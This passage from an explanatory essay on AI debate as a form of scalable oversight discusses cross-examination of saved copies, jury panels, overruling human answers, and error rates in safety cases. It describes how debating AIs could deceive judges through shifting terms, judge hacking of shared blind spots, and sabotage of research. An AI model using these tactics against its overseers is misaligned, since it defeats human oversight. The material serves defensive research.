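The rule would also throw away useful doubts, like that of the student who sensed that the nicotine argument was weak but could not have named the flaw. The rule would let every obfuscated argument through, because nobody can name the step that fails. A safer protocol would treat an unexplained doubt as a reason to look further, but not as grounds for rejection.

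### Cross-examining a copy of the debater

Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination in 2020 because dishonest debaters were winning with ambiguous wording. Suppose Alice says that patients' exposure to a drug is "low". In one part of her argument "low" means too low to harm an adult, and in another it means too low to harm a child. Whenever Bob attacks one meaning, Alice says she meant the other.

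A protocol can stop this when the debaters are AIs, because AIs can be copied. It saves a copy of Alice at the moment she makes the claim, and Bob can later ask the copy what "low" meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that now suits Alice best. If its answer conflicts with what Alice says now, Bob shows the judge both. Police question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. Cross-examination in court is weaker in this respect, because the witness remembers everything said so far.

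The method suits non-experts well because it turns a shift in meaning that may be spread over a long argument into two short answers that contradict each other. It could also catch inconsistencies that nobody notices when different people judge different steps. In theory, it also extends the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

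Experiments with human debaters can't fully reproduce the cross-examination of a saved copy, as UK AISI points out, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it later. Michael and colleagues' debates did not use cross-examination. A teammate who helped plan the argument and then left the room could stand in for the copy. But two honest people can mean slightly different things by the same word, so conflicting answers from them would be weaker evidence of a trick.

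Cross-examination does not help against a false story that Alice tells consistently. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments but lacks cross-examination's protection against shifting terms. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two methods.

### Panels of judges

The usual argument for panels comes from an 18th-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, the first of the results that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* discusses. If each judge is right with the same probability p, above one half, and the judges err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. For seven judges, the probability that at least four are right is

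35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

The numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the ways to choose which four, five or six of the seven judges are right. If each judge is right 58% of the time, about as often as people were after the debates about unfamiliar science, the majority is right about 67% of the time. It would take about 63 such judges to reach 90%.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If a shared error lowers each judge's accuracy to 45%, a majority vote of seven judges is right about 39% of the time, and a majority vote of 63 about 21%.

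Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that AI debaters could cause this deliberately by steering an argument towards the judge's blind spots. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries as a partial remedy and call for other remedies. Voudouris warns that a jury helps only if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that it can amplify errors they share.

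Suppose a debater finds a blind spot that lowers a juror's accuracy from 58% to 45%. If all seven jurors have it, the majority is right 39% of the time. If only three have it, the majority is right about 55% of the time. So diversity can protect a jury if the jurors differ in the weakness the debater exploits. A jury of mixed ages and political views might be less vulnerable to a political argument, but it would be no better at spotting a missing fact about metal fatigue if none of its members knew any metallurgy. Diversity also might not stop a jury from accepting a weak argument for a believable conclusion, since people of all kinds tend to do this.

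Average accuracy can also make a panel look safer than it is. With these figures, a panel of seven is nine percentage points more accurate than a single judge on ordinary questions, but six points less accurate when all the jurors share the blind spot. A researcher would therefore see an average benefit from the panel unless the blind spot came up in more than about 60% of the test debates. A debater trained to win might then bring it up in nearly every debate. Carro and colleagues found that their human panels gained from voting but not from discussion. They acknowledge that they measured only average performance, because their debaters defended statements the researchers had chosen.

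UK AISI asks in its research agenda whether overseers should give confident judges more weight. Carro and colleagues' data offer some support for this. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Only 27.6% of judgements met that standard, so an overseer who accepted only these judgements would have to send nearly three-quarters of the questions elsewhere. UK AISI also asks whether judges should make fewer decisions and spend longer on each. The best amount of time may depend on the question, since extra time is wasted on questions that are very easy or too hard for the judge.

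### Letting the opponent overrule some human answers

A protocol can also assume that judges share some errors and reject arguments that could depend on them. Geoffrey Irving, also of the UK AI Security Institute, suggests a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would hold under any set of human errors of that size.

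For example, suppose Alice argues that a food additive is safe, and her argument depends on one human judgement that a study was large enough. Bob can overrule that judgement and win. If Alice has several independent lines of evidence, each sufficient alone, he has to overrule a judgement in every one, which may take him over the limit. So the rule favours arguments with several independent supports, and an honest Alice can lose if her only argument has a single crucial step.

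The difficulty is deciding which set of questions ε is a fraction of. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could arrange for most debates to end on a question from that 1%. Researchers can watch trained debaters to see which questions they produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI research, training concentrates a system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

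Another objection, from a reader of Irving's post, is that the questions relevant to a topic may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If one question in a thousand is about metal fatigue and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule every human answer about metal fatigue, and Alice can never defend the bracket.

Bob also can't write out in advance a list of all the answers he would overrule, because the list would be far too long. Irving's solution uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, much as cross-examination uses a copy of Alice:

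1. The protocol shows Bob the question under debate and then saves Cliff.
2. It asks Cliff about a random sample of questions, to check that he doesn't overrule too many.
3. Alice and Bob debate. When they need a human answer, the protocol asks Cliff whether to overrule it, and if he says yes, Bob supplies the answer.
4. The protocol resets Cliff after each question, so that he can't change his policy as the debate goes on.

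Cliff has to work out before the debate which human answers he would distrust, and Irving concedes that this could be very hard.

Nobody knows how large ε should be either, since many of the questions have no answer key. In reply to a comment, Irving suggests comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger teams with more expertise and time. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admits that this option "isn't amazing", because it bases the margin of safety on how large ε can be before the system stops being useful, rather than on how often people are wrong.

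### How many judgements, and how accurate?

Debate may need so few human judgements that an overseer can put a lot of effort into each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must read to decide the debate correctly. If a problem's answer depends on all n bits of its input, this number grows at least in proportion to log n. Even for the hardest problems that debate can efficiently decide, it is at most a fixed multiple of log n, so doubling the input length raises this limit by only a fixed number of bits.

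These results assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Take the 23 bits that are enough for a computation with a million logic gates, and suppose that reading each bit correctly requires a human judgement that is right 95% of the time. If a single mistake can spoil the verdict, the chance of getting through all 23 without one is

0.95²³ ≈ 0.31

Giving each judgement to seven people and taking the majority would raise this to more than 99%, but would require 161 judgements. The 99% figure assumes that the seven people make errors independently. If they all misread the same part for the same reason, the extra judgements don't help.

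Buhl and colleagues rely on the same distinction between random and systematic errors in their safety case sketch, an outline of how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe to use. They expect judges' random errors to average out during training, but the system can learn to exploit systematic ones. The sketch therefore needs a limit on systematic error, though it leaves open how low that limit has to be. Developers could measure human error in mathematics, where they know the answers, but people might make different mistakes elsewhere. An AI model trained to imitate human judges does much of the judging in the sketch, and it could add its own errors.

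The sketch is more specific about how many errors the trained system itself can make. The system does AI research in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a paper, and is then reset. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every bad action that debate fails to prevent, and ask how many such actions it would take to sabotage the research. If the system takes 10,000 actions in a session and sabotage needs at least 50 bad ones, the error rate has to stay well below 0.5%. If one bad action were enough, the error rate would have to be almost zero. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to uses where a few mistakes can do little harm, and say that current techniques can't support a strong version of it.

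As a further safeguard, the developer holds several debates about each finished paper and uses it only if it passes them all. How much this helps depends on why a false paper might pass. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two reasons: the check may be unable to reveal the error, or the person may do the check wrongly. If the first happens 25% of the time and the second 15%, at most 40% of false papers pass one debate, and at most about 1% pass five independent debates. But a paper that passes because of a belief all the judges share will probably pass every time.

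### Who should check what?

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, one of which is that people can't verify work beyond their expertise. The obvious response is to divide the checking. For the aluminium bracket, an engineer or a materials database would check the claim about the endurance limit, and a non-expert would check whether tests in dry air support a conclusion about sea spray.

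Checked facts seem to help, since the best results from human judges came from debates with verified quotations. But they can also mislead, and in the debates about invented worlds, AI judges gave too much weight to a true but irrelevant statement. It would therefore be better to check the claims the two sides dispute, and to let both respond to the result before the judge decides.

Non-experts only have to choose which steps an expert should look at. A non-expert who doubts a step can ask for the missing warrant, which turns a question of structure into a claim that an expert can check. This answers the main objection to dividing the work, which is that non-experts can't reliably give the final ruling on an inference because many warrants are specific to the field.

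The figures for German students suggest how much expert time could be saved by having non-experts flag steps for an expert to check. In a 20-step argument with one flaw, von der Mühlen's students would flag about four steps on average, and these would include the flawed one 58% of the time. An expert who picked four steps at random would include it about 20% of the time. On Münchow and colleagues' text about self-attention, which students found harder, they would flag the flawed step 48% of the time, compared with 18% for an expert who checked the same number of steps at random. The expert would still miss some flaws even when checking the right step, and students might do worse in a field further from their own.

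An AI system trained against these non-experts would learn to produce the flaws they miss. On the harder text, students flagged the long-winded circular argument only 24% of the time, not much more often than sound steps (16%). If a system produced only such flaws, the non-experts' choices would be little better than random, and with subtler flaws they could be worse. The expert should therefore also check some steps at random, including ones that nobody doubted. If these checks find more flaws than expected from the non-experts' record, the system may have learned what they miss.
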